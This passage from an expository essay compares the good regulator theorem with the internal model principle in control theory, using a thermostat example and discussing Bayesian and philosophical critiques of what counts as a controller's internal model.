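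Other disturbances need other models. Suppose the outdoor temperature swings smoothly between 0 °C and 10 °C every 24 hours. The integral controller then lets the room temperature vary by about 0.14 °C either side of 20 °C, because the heating needed keeps changing. To remove this error, the controller needs a component that can keep oscillating with a 24-hour period while its input is zero. This fits Conant's remark about constraints in the sequence of disturbances, since feedback can cancel a disturbance completely only if the disturbance follows a pattern that the controller can generate.

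### Why the principle is not a special case of the 1970 theorem

The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle share a slogan but differ in almost everything else, although Wikipedia describes the principle as the theorem restricted to ordinary differential equations.

| | Good regulator theorem | Internal model principle |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator senses | The system state | The regulated variable or its error |
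| Success | Minimal outcome entropy | Zero error in the long run, despite small changes in the plant |
| What it models | The states of the system | The disturbance and reference signals |
| What the model consists of | An action for each state | A part of the controller with the same dynamics as the signals |

Francis and Wonham's internal model principle is not a special case of the 1970 theorem. If it were, every regulator that the theorem covers and that differential equations can describe would need an internal model in Francis and Wonham's sense. A heater that responds only to the weather is a counterexample. In a room that its designer understands perfectly, it keeps the temperature at 20 °C, so the outcome has zero entropy, and its action is a function of the weather, as the theorem requires. But it has no integrator or other memory.

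*The Algorithmic Regulator* more accurately describes the model in the internal model principle as a dynamical replica of the source of the signals, under stated assumptions about structure. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, say that the principle "in some sense" formalises claims like Conant and Ashby's. That description is reasonable if it is not taken to mean that one theorem follows from the other.

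### What the integrator knows

Later versions of the principle don't require linear equations. Wonham (2018) assumes internal stability, perfect regulation, error feedback and "exosystem detectability", which means that the controller can observe the source of the signals through the feedback loop even while regulation is perfect. Baltieri and colleagues restate a version of this kind in discrete time, with four assumptions:

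- An environment runs by itself and disturbs the plant, and the controller senses the plant.
- From any starting point, the plant and environment eventually enter a set of target states and stay there.
- Once they have settled there, the controller's own changes no longer depend on what it senses.
- Each state of the settled environment occurs with exactly one state of the plant and controller.

The second assumption includes the goal that the 1970 measure omits. The target may also depend on the environment, so it can require the room's temperature to follow the dial's setting.

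From the first three assumptions, Baltieri and colleagues prove that the settled controller is a model of the whole system, including itself. The more familiar conclusion, that the controller models the environment, requires the fourth assumption, which they find hard to motivate. A "model" here is a homomorphic copy, like the lamp that is lit at odd hours. The 1970 proof does not establish that a regulator is a model in this stronger sense.

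The third assumption excludes many good controllers. A thermostat that must hold a room between 19 °C and 21 °C while people keep opening the door has to keep reacting to its readings. Baltieri and colleagues give noise combined with a margin for error as a case where the assumption fails. The principle therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary household thermostat, which switches the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one.

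Baltieri and colleagues also show that whenever a controller has a model in this sense, an observer can interpret it as a Bayesian reasoner that keeps track of a hidden state. Like Virgo and colleagues, they use sets of possible states instead of probabilities. When the integral term has settled at 20, for example, the observer can interpret the controller as believing that it is 0 °C outside. This reasoner is odd because nothing it senses affects its beliefs. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that the control theorists' definition of a model is too narrow from a Bayesian point of view.

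In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani thinks the definition is far too broad. He argues that systems can qualify as having internal models under both the principle and the 1970 theorem without using any, so neither is evidence that an agent needs one. In his view, a model has to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions.

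Kennaway would presumably agree, since he gives PID controllers as an example of control without models. Yet the "I" in PID is the integrator that Francis and Wonham's followers count as an internal model. The controller certainly uses the number stored in the integrator, because that number sets the heating. But the number isn't a reliable record of the weather, because it reflects only how much heat the room needs. With the window ajar and 0 °C outside, it settles at 24, as it would with the window closed and −4 °C outside.
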